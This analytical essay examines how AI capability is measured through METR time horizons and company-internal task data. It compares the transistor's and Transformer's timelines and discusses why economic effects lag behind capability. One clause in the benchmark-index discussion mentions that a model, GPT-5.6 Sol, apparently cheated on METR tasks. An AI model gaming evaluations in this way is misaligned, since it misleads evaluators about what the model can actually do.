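A score of 65% doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they miss may be the hardest ones. The share of tasks completed acceptably can also rise unevenly. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time produces a fully acceptable result about 1% of the time. At 90% per requirement, that rises to about 35%, and at 95% to about 60%. A manager who looks only at finished work would see almost no improvement for a long time and then rapid improvement.

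The test can also hide progress because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the staff keep replacing such tasks with harder ones, every model could fall short of the employee standard in every future round, even as models take over more of the work.

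The judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included grading philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. METR staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Both can be true if a competent design can still be one that METR's researchers wouldn't want to use.

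Those ratings show improvement, but they have no unit, so we can't tell whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is one doubling or five. That means we can't compare it with the growth of the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

### Naam's comparison of benchmark and internal horizons

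The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can do inside companies, and he has tried to estimate by how much. For the internal horizon, he uses OpenAI's November report and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the benchmark horizon, he converts a model's ECI score into the METR horizon that score implies. He then divides the benchmark horizon by the internal one to get the ratios below.

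| Source of the benchmark horizon | Compared with OpenAI's tasks | Compared with Google's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the company's own model | 33 times | 41 times |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI score of the leading model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

The leading model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the first row is based on the same internal figures, the companies' own models had converted horizons of a little over six hours.

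**Choice of index.** Critics object that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, since it covers much more than software. GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150 and a 50% horizon of about 3.6 hours. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra's score at 166, and its horizon is around 40 hours, so the horizon doubles with every 4.6 points. Astra's score on software benchmarks alone is 164, and converting that score instead would shorten its horizon by only about a quarter. Explaining a factor of 33 would take 23 points, more than the whole 16-point difference between GPT-5 and Astra.

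Skipping the conversion makes more difference. If β is 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 33 times. METR's tasks may also give distorted results when success depends on how METR treats cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

**One laboratory being ahead.** OpenAI's and Google's data can't show what Anthropic's models do at Anthropic. This is a good objection to the last row of the table, which compares their internal results with the best model from any company. Comparing each company's results with its own model cuts the ratios by a factor of about four, to 33 and 41, and these don't depend on who is ahead.

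Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. We can't convert this share into a horizon for unassisted work.

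Internal success rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate to agents. Researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, which makes the rates too high. They can also give agents harder work as the models improve, which hides some of the improvement. There is some evidence that users are becoming more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who had submitted a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI grouped its internal tasks by length, which removes part of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

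**Impossible tasks.** A model may fail some internal tasks because nobody could have done them with the information given. Benchmark designers can remove such tasks, but researchers often discover that a task is impossible only after trying it. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an 80% horizon. The next table assumes that METR's formula with β = 0.6 describes success on the possible tasks.

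| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shorter by | 50% horizon shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 15% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 20% | no horizon left | 2.3 times |

If 17 or 18% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would produce a ratio of 33. Because Naam chose 80% success, his result is very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks, which nobody has measured.

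The 50% horizon is a better test of this objection. We can estimate it by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October figures, using the geometric midpoint of each group's task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The estimate is about 2 hours 13 minutes, one eighteenth of the benchmark's 40 hours. To explain that gap, about two fifths of the tasks would have to be impossible. The objection can account for much of Naam's ratio, but agents would still do substantially worse on OpenAI's work than on METR's tasks.

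Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which is another reason to distrust the exact ratio. Naam's internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within that range. If the same holds for company tasks, a small difference in ability could move such a horizon to 5 or 25 minutes.

### Whether growth is slower as well

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's figures for March and October gives a mixed answer.

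| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its older trend of seven. The 80% horizon hardly grew, though this estimate is less reliable because it lies far below the two to eight hours that the data cover. Still, the pattern makes sense if agents are improving faster at completing longer tasks than at completing short ones dependably. A company that needs dependable agents would then see less progress than one that can check every result and discard the failures.

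METR found exponential trends in other fields similar to its main one, though at different levels, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. This supports the view that horizons on real work are shorter than on benchmarks but growing at a similar rate. However, these results also come from benchmarks, so horizons may be growing more slowly on tasks that nobody knows how to score.

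Records of discoveries avoid some of the problems with test tasks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish, a contest for compressing text and the training of a small language model. None had clearly accelerated, even though AI had contributed to records in two of them. Discoveries of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities, however, had accelerated. This suggests that growth in real work differs by field, and that a programming benchmark is a poor guide to real work as a whole. The study predates the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, though.

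For delegated research at OpenAI, the 50% horizon would have to double 4.2 times from its October level to reach 40 hours. That would happen in early 2028 at METR's latest pace, in mid-2028 if the horizon keeps doubling every five months, and in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months. The five-month estimate comes from only two readings, and part of the growth between them may have come from a change in what researchers chose to delegate.

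## Comparing timescales: transistor to microprocessor, Transformer to ChatGPT

Agents that could complete week-long research tasks by 2028 or 2029 would be a large change from 2026, when most firms still report no effect of AI on employment or productivity. People who expect large effects often respond by comparing AI with early computing. The microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, came 24 years after the transistor, while ChatGPT came only five and a half years after the Transformer, the design it is built on. They argue that the transistor had modest effects for years before it transformed the economy, so a few years of modest effects from AI are weak evidence about how large its effects will eventually be.

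That conclusion is mostly right, but the two intervals are weak evidence for it because their lengths depend heavily on which events we choose as the start and end.

### The two timelines

| Transistor | Years after the start | Transformer | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transistor, December 1947 | 0 | Transformer paper, June 2017 | 0 |
| Integrated circuit, September 1958 | 10.7 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.0 |
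| Microprocessor, November 1971 | 23.9 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.5 |
| IBM Personal Computer, August 1981 | 33.7 | December 2026 | 9.5 |

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs first amplified a signal with a transistor on 16 December 1947. When Bell Labs announced the device the next summer, the technical press was far more receptive than the newspapers, according to IEEE-USA InSight. The New York Times gave it four and a half inches at the bottom of page 46 (Los Angeles Times, *It’s Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched*, 1987).

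For the next decade, manufacturers sold transistors as separate parts that had to be wired together. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND history of the industry, describes how Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a circuit from a single piece of semiconductor in 1958 and Robert Noyce of Fairchild found a practical way to manufacture such circuits in 1959. Intel announced its 4004 microprocessor in 1971. RedShark News' *How a simple switch changed civilisation* mentions a rival claim that a Texas Instruments chip was the first microprocessor, but that chip dates from the same year, so the interval hardly changes.

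Mass personal computing took even longer. Several companies began selling ready-made home computers in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981. The US Census Bureau found that 8% of households had a computer in 1984 and 51% had one in 2000, more than half a century after the invention of the transistor.

A Transformer is a neural network that processes each word of a text using the other words, and calculates how much weight to give each one through a mechanism called attention. Most earlier designs processed text one word at a time, but a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

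*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer mainly as a better way to translate. The larger model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German. OpenAI used the same basic design for GPT-3 in 2020. ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of GPT-3, passed a million users in about a week, according to Turner's *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years*.

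The Transformer is now nine and a half years old, the age the transistor reached in mid-1957, more than a year before the first integrated circuit. The dates alone don't indicate whether the Transformer's most important products are still decades away, or whether AI develops about four times as fast and has already had its equivalent of the microprocessor.

### What an observer could have seen in 1965

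The integrated circuit is the better example of a technology that looked minor at first. The chips that Moore found most economical in 1965 had only about 50 components, and many chips on sale had fewer. Fairchild's μL914, for example, had four transistors and six resistors.

The first circuits were also very expensive. The Navy paid Texas Instruments $1,000 each for 64 of them to test in its Polaris missile programme, and they arrived too late to use, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. The Apollo guidance computer needed about 4,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, or around $100,000 per computer. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that few buyers outside aerospace and the military valued small size and low power consumption enough to pay such prices.

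Even well-informed commercial buyers avoided integrated circuits. In 1960, IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, yet it decided not to use them in its new 360 series of computers. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates IBM's first computer with integrated circuits to 1969, five years after a start-up called Scientific Data Systems shipped one.

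Slomovic gives yearly sales of integrated circuits and the government's share of them. Subtracting one from the other shows what everyone else bought.

| Year | Total sales, $ million | To the US government | To other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 |

The government figures for 1963 and 1964 are estimates. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), based on a survey of manufacturers, put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65%, with 33% going to industry and less than 2% to consumers, mostly in hearing aids. Slomovic's government figure is higher, perhaps partly because it includes civilian agencies such as NASA. By either account, the integrated circuit was mainly a military product and almost absent from ordinary life.

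The growth in sales to other buyers was a better guide to the future. They bought perhaps $1 million worth in 1963 and $70 million worth three years later. Prices were falling fast enough to explain this growth. By late 1965 the μL914 cost 99 cents, while Electronics World estimated that a manufacturer would spend about $6 to build the same circuit from separate parts. The technology seemed to matter very little in 1964, but its price and range of customers were changing quickly enough to raise doubt that this would last.

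People in the industry did forecast rapid growth. Herman Fialkov, an executive at the manufacturer General Instrument, told the magazine that independent experts expected sales of $80 to $90 million in 1965 and $400 million by 1968. Slomovic's table gives sales of $79 million and $312 million for those years, so the three-year forecast was about 28% too high.

They had more trouble imagining the uses. The magazine's suggestions included a car radio that fits into the cigarette lighter socket and an earpiece radio with its tuner worn on the wrist. The closest it came to personal computing was a low-cost computer for small firms. Moore did foresee home computers that year, nearly a decade before Xerox's pioneering personal computer, the Alto, as the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) points out. But he hedged by adding "or at least terminals connected to a central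 computer".

### Changing the start and the finish

The comparison of 24 years with five and a half uses two different kinds of endpoint. A microprocessor is a component that companies build into other products, while people use ChatGPT directly. The first transistor products that people used directly arrived much sooner than the microprocessor.

The Computer History Museum's *Amplifying History* identifies a Sonotone hearing aid, on sale in December 1952, as the first commercial product with a transistor. It cost $229.50 and still contained two vacuum tubes, the bulky glass devices that transistors replaced. The museum's *1952* reports that 97% of hearing aids used only transistors by 1954, so transistors took over one small market while they were still almost invisible elsewhere. In October 1954, a pocket radio called the Regency TR-1 went on sale for $49.95. It sold more than 100,000 units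 and made "transistor" a familiar word.

The radio came 6.8 years after the transistor, and ChatGPT came 5.5 years after the Transformer, so most of the contrast disappears with these endpoints. One could object that 100,000 radios are a small success next to ChatGPT's first week. Invention and Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket* estimates that by 1954 the industry had made only about a million germanium transistors, the main kind. Americans bought transistor radios on a mass scale later in the decade, and imports alone exceeded six million in 1959, according to the trade magazine TWICE. If mass adoption is the endpoint, the transistor took about twice as long as the Transformer to reach it.

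ChatGPT wasn't the first consumer use of a Transformer either. Google began using BERT, a language model based on the design, in its search engine in October 2019. That was less than two and a half years after the Transformer paper, and less than half the time from the transistor to the hearing aid. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* says BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Most people who searched had no reason to notice, so a technology can be in wide use while it appears to be having no effect.

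GPT-3 may be a closer equivalent of the microprocessor than ChatGPT, because it was a general-purpose component that other companies could build into their products. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in June 2020, three years after the Transformer paper. Using GPT-3 for the comparison widens the gap between the two timescales, making the interval from transistor to microprocessor eight times as long as the one from Transformer to GPT-3.

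The starting dates are just as uncertain. Researchers had been adding attention to older kinds of translation model since 2014, before Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer. Counting from 2014, ChatGPT took about eight years. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, the roboticist Brooks traces neural networks back to work by McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. The transistor also had a precursor in 1939, when William Shockley of Bell Labs tried and failed to build a solid-state amplifier.

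| Start and finish | Transistor | Transformer | Transistor's interval divided by Transformer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to general-purpose technology | 1947 to the microprocessor: 23.9 years | 2017 to ChatGPT: 5.5 years | 4.4 |
| Invention to first popular consumer product | 1947 to the Regency radio: 6.8 years | 2017 to ChatGPT: 5.5 years | 1.2 |
| Early precursor to general-purpose technology | 1939 to the microprocessor: 32 years | 1943 to ChatGPT: 79 years | 0.4 |

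Each of these definitions is defensible, and the last one makes the Transformer's history the slower of the two. Anyone who chooses the endpoints after seeing the result can therefore show that AI is moving faster than computing did, at about the same pace, or more slowly.

### Why ChatGPT could spread so quickly

ChatGPT's users already had computers, phones and internet connections, and OpenAI let them try it for free. Someone who wanted a transistor radio in 1954 had to find a shop that sold one and pay roughly $600 in today's money. Part of the difference between the two intervals therefore reflects the state of the world in 1954 and 2022 rather than how quickly the technologies developed.

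The Transformer's history depends on the transistor's. Vaswani and colleagues used eight Nvidia P100 chips, each containing about 15 billion transistors. The Transformer could develop quickly because engineers had already spent seventy years on the hardware it needed.

Doublings may also be a better unit than years for comparing technologies that depend on exponential growth. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, 11 doublings from a single one. At the rate Moore had observed, about one doubling a year, that growth alone would take about 11 years, which is most of the time between the integrated circuit and the microprocessor. Training compute grew from 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the larger model in the Transformer paper to about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, nearly 14 doublings in three years.

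That count exaggerates the growth, because the 2017 model was small for its time. One older translation system in the same paper used about 50 times as much compute. Counting from that system gives eight doublings, still one every four and a half months. The Transformer's shorter wait may therefore be due more to faster growth in inputs than to anything special about the design. If so, forecasters should expect longer waits if spending on compute levels off.

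### Technologies that stayed quiet or stalled

The transistor and the Transformer come to mind because both succeeded. To learn anything from the years when they had little visible impact, we also need to know what happened to other technologies that went through similar periods.

The American military programmes to shrink electronics in the 1950s, several of which Slomovic describes, are a good set of cases because they had similar aims and customers. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy between 1950 and 1953 to shrink circuits and automate their assembly. It worked, but new methods of making transistors had overtaken it by the time it ended. The Army spent $26 million on its Micromodule programme between 1957 and 1963, and the Air Force backed "molecular electronics", which aimed to replace whole circuits with blocks of material that had no part-for-part match with the circuits'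 components. Kilby's integrated circuit didn't fit into any of these programmes.

In 1958 all of these approaches were obscure, with few products and hardly any customers, so an observer could not have picked the winner by how well known each one was. The integrated circuit attracted no more attention than the others and had less official support.

A technology can also meet its technical goals and still be little used. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very-high-speed integrated circuits for weapons, which eventually cost nearly $1 billion. The first phase met its target of a fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips. By 1988, however, only one military system, the F-111D jet, was getting the new chips. Managers of weapons programmes didn't want to risk untried parts, and the new chips cost more than older ones. Other manufacturers were pursuing similar chips for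 commercial markets, so the general direction was sound even though the programme's own chips had few users.

Computing has many other examples. Several chip makers sold magnetic bubble memory in the late 1970s as a replacement for disks, and most abandoned it within a decade. IBM worked for years on a computer with superconducting switches before cancelling the project in 1983. Outside computing, Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

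From AI, Brooks names fuzzy logic, knowledge-based systems that were supposed to revolutionise medicine, and IBM's Watson, which was supposed to do the same after winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* These attracted a lot of attention because people expected each to lead to human-level intelligence before long. None met the early expectations, he writes, but almost all had a lasting effect in forms that people hadn't imagined.

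Brooks put large language models on the same list in March 2023 and wrote that GPT models cannot reason, though he asked himself in the same essay whether he was "just pattern matching". Models have since completed week-long software tasks, and that judgment is now out of date. A list of past disappointments was as unreliable a guide to this technology as a list of past successes would have been.

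### How much weight a quiet period deserves

Bayes' rule shows what a forecaster can infer from a technology's early years. If "quiet" means having no large visible effects so far, then

odds after = odds before × P(quiet | succeeds) / P(quiet | fails)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new technology has a 10% chance of eventually having large effects. Suppose also that 90% of technologies that succeed have little visible impact in their first five years, as do 98% of those that fail. Five years of little visible impact would then lower the chance of success only from 10% to 9.3%, because nearly all technologies start this way.

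A longer period without visible effects is stronger evidence of failure. If only 30% of successful technologies still have no visible effects after twenty years, compared with 95% of failures, the chance that such a technology will succeed falls to 3.4%. The transistor had visible effects well before then, since it was in millions of radios by its twelfth year. The 24-year wait for the microprocessor therefore does not excuse twenty years without visible effects, because transistors were already in wide use during that wait.

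Success becomes more likely when there is evidence that is more common among successes than among failures, such as falling costs and rapid growth in sales to buyers who have cheaper alternatives. A quiet period, however long, is not such evidence. Integrated circuits had both falling costs and this kind of sales growth by 1966, while the Pentagon's high-speed chips had neither in 1988.

Close to a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so the Transformer is no longer obscure in the way the integrated circuit was in 1964. But the 24 years from the transistor to the microprocessor are a poor guide to how long the Transformer's economic effects will stay small, because they cover only the time it took to invent a product. After that, offices still had to buy computers and reorganise their work around them.

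## Allowing for the delay between capability and visible effect

A new capability can take years to show up in economic statistics. It may still fall short of what employers need, or firms may have to reorganise before they gain from it. A slow step elsewhere in the same process may hold up the result. Statisticians may also not count the work firms do to adapt as output. Forecasters who allow for these delays have to say roughly how long they expect each to last, because a forecast that allows unlimited delay would fit any evidence.

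### Thresholds

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 5 minutes, and the horizon doubles every four months. An employer wants to hand over a task that takes a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. That is 1,920 times longer than 5 minutes, so the horizon needs about 11 doublings, or 44 months, to reach 160 hours. METR's formula, with β = 0.6 as before, gives the model's chance of completing the task at any point during those months.

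| Months from the start | 50% time horizon | Chance of completing the 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 1% |
| 12 | 40 minutes | 4% |
| 24 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 11% |
| 36 | 43 hours | 31% |
| 44 | 171 hours | 51% |

After two years the horizon has grown 64-fold, but the model still fails the task almost nine times in ten. An employer who tests it once a year could easily conclude that it isn't improving. An employer who needs 80% success has to wait another 3.3 doublings, until month 57.

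These numbers are close to the real ones. Doubling every four months from GPT-4o's 5 minutes in May 2024 would give 15 hours by November 2026, which is more than one doubling short of the working week METR reported.

A threshold can explain why people keep doing a particular task for years. It explains a delay across a whole economy less well, because an economy contains tasks of every length. Models should reach the thresholds for short, easily checked tasks early, so some effects should appear in fields such as translation or programming long before models take over month-long projects.

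Thresholds are also hard to locate in advance. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, gives the example of self-driving cars, which had covered millions of miles by then but were still not ready for general use 16 years after a promising competition in 2007. Engineers kept discovering new requirements as the cars improved. One car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete, and people learned to disable others by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The post argues that progress on such problems raises our estimate of how much work remains. It also predicted that human-level AI would take decades, partly because language models had succeeded only at tasks lasting a few minutes, but that evidence is now out of date.

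### Reorganising factories around electric motors

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for long delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Light bulbs were on sale by about 1880. *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* cites David's figures showing that, at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery.

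Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) puts the delay between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factories at about fifty years. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts from the shaft drove all the machines. Builders stacked these factories on several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the shaft, belts and layout, and gained little. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory. That required new equipment and often a new building, which made little sense while the old factory still worked.

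David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute a delayed but marked acceleration of productivity growth in American manufacturing after the First World War to factories designed around electric power. The new designs saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

A technology's early effects can be the opposite of its later ones. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods between farms and stations. Roots of Progress quotes an American agricultural census of 1860 on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Anyone who judged steam power then by how many horses it had replaced would have misjudged the direction of its long-term effect, and early job counts could mislead people about AI in the same way.

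The delays in these histories include time spent improving the technology as well as time spent reorganising work. Much of the wait for steam power was for better engines. The first practical steam engine, in 1712, could pump water but could not turn a wheel smoothly, and steam engines never became light enough for most farm work. If AI improves faster than steam engines did, that part of the delay will be shorter, but people may still need about as long to redesign their work.

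### The slowest step

If AI makes a share s of a process k times faster, the new total time, as a share of the old, is

1 − s + s/k

Suppose a contract takes 20 days: a lawyer spends two drafting it and 18 waiting for the client and the other side. Drafting ten times faster reduces the total to 18.2 days, and drafting a hundred times faster reduces it to 18.02. The second tenfold improvement is as large as the first on a capability chart, but it saves the client only about four hours.

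Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this situation is common. Earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI handles well, and the steps that remain slow often depend on regulation or other outside constraints. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. In law and scientific research, competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many filings, the lawyers are more productive by one measure, but the court doesn't decide the case any sooner.

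A better model will eventually pass a threshold, but it may not ease a bottleneck of this kind. Somebody has to change the process, and the incentive to do so grows as the other steps become cheaper.

### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then rose to almost 3% a year for about a decade, partly because computers were becoming cheaper to make and partly because firms in other industries had learned to use them.

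Transistor counts doubled about ten times between 1973 and 1995, a roughly thousandfold increase, while productivity growth was weak. Anyone who judged progress in chips by productivity growth would have missed that increase, so weak aggregate figures can be a poor guide to capability.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains part of this pattern by how statisticians count investment. Firms that adopt a technology with many uses have to retrain staff, rewrite software and design new procedures. This work has lasting value, but most of it does not appear in the accounts as an asset.

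A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them work on reorganising the firm instead. Each year they create new methods worth $1 million, the same as the goods they would otherwise have produced, and these methods later earn 15% a year.

| Period | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including new methods |
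|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Each of the two years of change | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | $10.3 million | $10.3 million |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then jumps by 14%. The firm was as productive as ever during the two years, but the accounts omitted part of its output. The later gain is overstated because the firm now uses $2 million of uncounted capital. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

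For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that went into it. With one kind of new investment, it is

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the value of the uncounted investment that comes with each dollar of counted investment, s is counted investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment and g_K is the growth rate of all capital. If m is 2, s is 1%, AI investment grows 40% a year and capital grows 3%, measured productivity growth is 0.74 percentage points too low. If AI investment later stops growing when it reaches 3% of output, measured growth becomes 0.18 points too high. Some of a future boom in measured productivity could therefore come from a slowdown in investment.

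Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether AI could explain slow growth in the 2010s. American output grew 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, a difference worth $107 billion in 2017. By one estimate, companies invested $26 to $39 billion in AI in 2016. To account for the $107 billion, each of those dollars would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment alongside it. The researchers considered this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller.

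The longer record suggests that uncounted investment explains only a modest part of weak productivity growth. After adjusting for it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. That increase adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those 13 years, while growth in American output per hour had slowed by more than a percentage point. The slowdown was also widespread, with productivity growth slowing after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, according to *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides on the same work by Syverson (2022).

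The method also depends on share prices, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden assets from the amount by which a firm's market value exceeds its recorded assets. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the estimate will include assets that don't exist. The J-curve also can't explain weak results at firms that have barely started to adapt, because they have made little investment that could go unrecorded.

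### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor combine several of these delays in one account. They compare AI with electricity and expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Narayanan's slides list different limits on speed at each stage between a new method and its full effect.

| Stage | Limits on speed |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
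| Products | A capable model may be unreliable, and the last rare failures take longest to fix |
| Early adoption | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Improving capability does not remove the limits on adaptation, so adaptation sets the pace of the largest effects even if capability doubles every few months. Narayanan argues that slow adoption can also delay further innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use.

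Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on what they do with it. Two examples, both now old, suggest that diffusion can be slow. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

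Their guide also criticises a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users within two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook. Curious people can try a free chatbot in an afternoon, but two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. According to the guide, the number of users only doubled over the following year.

Their account is weak because it rules out so little. They call their central claim very weak and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Their one prediction that people can check soon is that the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Even so, they expect outside bottlenecks to persist, since a better technical design does not change a law or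 a hospital's procedures.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Adopting AI requires little new equipment, since most firms already have computers and internet connections, as ChatGPT's first users did. Suppliers can also give every customer a better model on the day they release it, whereas an old motor stayed in place until somebody replaced it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion slightly, but think learning and reorganisation take most of the time.

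AI might also do some of that work. Agents can connect old databases, rewrite software, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions. Adaptation would then speed up as capability improves, which did not happen with electric motors. Suppose a firm takes ten years to adapt and spends six of them on this kind of work. If agents make the work three times faster, adaptation takes six years. Even if they do it instantly, adaptation takes four years, because the firm still has to negotiate with its staff, satisfy regulators and decide what to change.

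New firms may avoid much of that delay. A start-up has no old procedures to replace, so it can organise itself around AI from the beginning and take customers from older rivals. This works best in markets such as software, where a company needs little capital and no licence, and is slower in health care or banking.

OpenAI sends engineers to help customers, including the tractor maker John Deere, adapt to AI, which suggests that in 2025 this work still required people. But researchers are delegating a growing range of tasks to agents, which suggests that this could change. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the effects may be gradual at first but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, since slow early effects are compatible with either view. To support a forecast of faster diffusion, though, one would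 need to show that the later stages are getting shorter.

### Adoption, productivity and revenue in 2026

The share of large American firms using AI rose from about 30% to about 40% during 2026, according to the Census Bureau's survey. This figure doesn't measure how much work AI does at those firms, because a firm counts the same whether one department uses a chatbot or every department has redesigned its work around AI.

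Surveys have found little effect of AI on productivity so far, with nine in ten executives reporting none at their own firms over three years. But managers would struggle to notice a 1% gain among the other changes in a business, and few firms know how productive they would have been without AI. The answers are good evidence against a large average effect up to the time of the survey, but weak evidence about small gains or what models can do.

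Industry statistics show more change. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports on a group of white-collar industries that employ 20% of American workers and produce more than 40% of the country's output. Their output kept growing over three years while their employment fell 1.9% from its peak, so output per worker rose. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, argues that these industries have become the main source of a national surge in productivity.

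Their employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Firms could not have reorganised around ChatGPT by then, so something else must have started the decline, although AI may have prolonged it. Levanon (2026), in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, attributed the strong productivity growth only partly to AI. Carollo and colleagues, in their Federal Reserve paper, give still more weight to older causes.

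Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than user counts, because customers have to give up something else to pay. It can also reveal fast growth while an industry is too small to affect national statistics. Anthropic's yearly revenue was less than $9 billion, or about 0.03% of American output, when it announced its plan for debt-financed data centres and chips. If that revenue tripled every year, it would still be less than 1% of today's American output after three years.

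Sales figures can overstate AI's value, because customers may be paying for experiments that they later abandon, and some of the customers are AI companies spending investors' money. They can also understate it when prices fall, since the same revenue then buys far more use. Renewals by firms outside the AI industry, at prices that cover the supplier's costs, would be much stronger evidence than total revenue that AI is worth paying for.

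### Jobs that firms did not create

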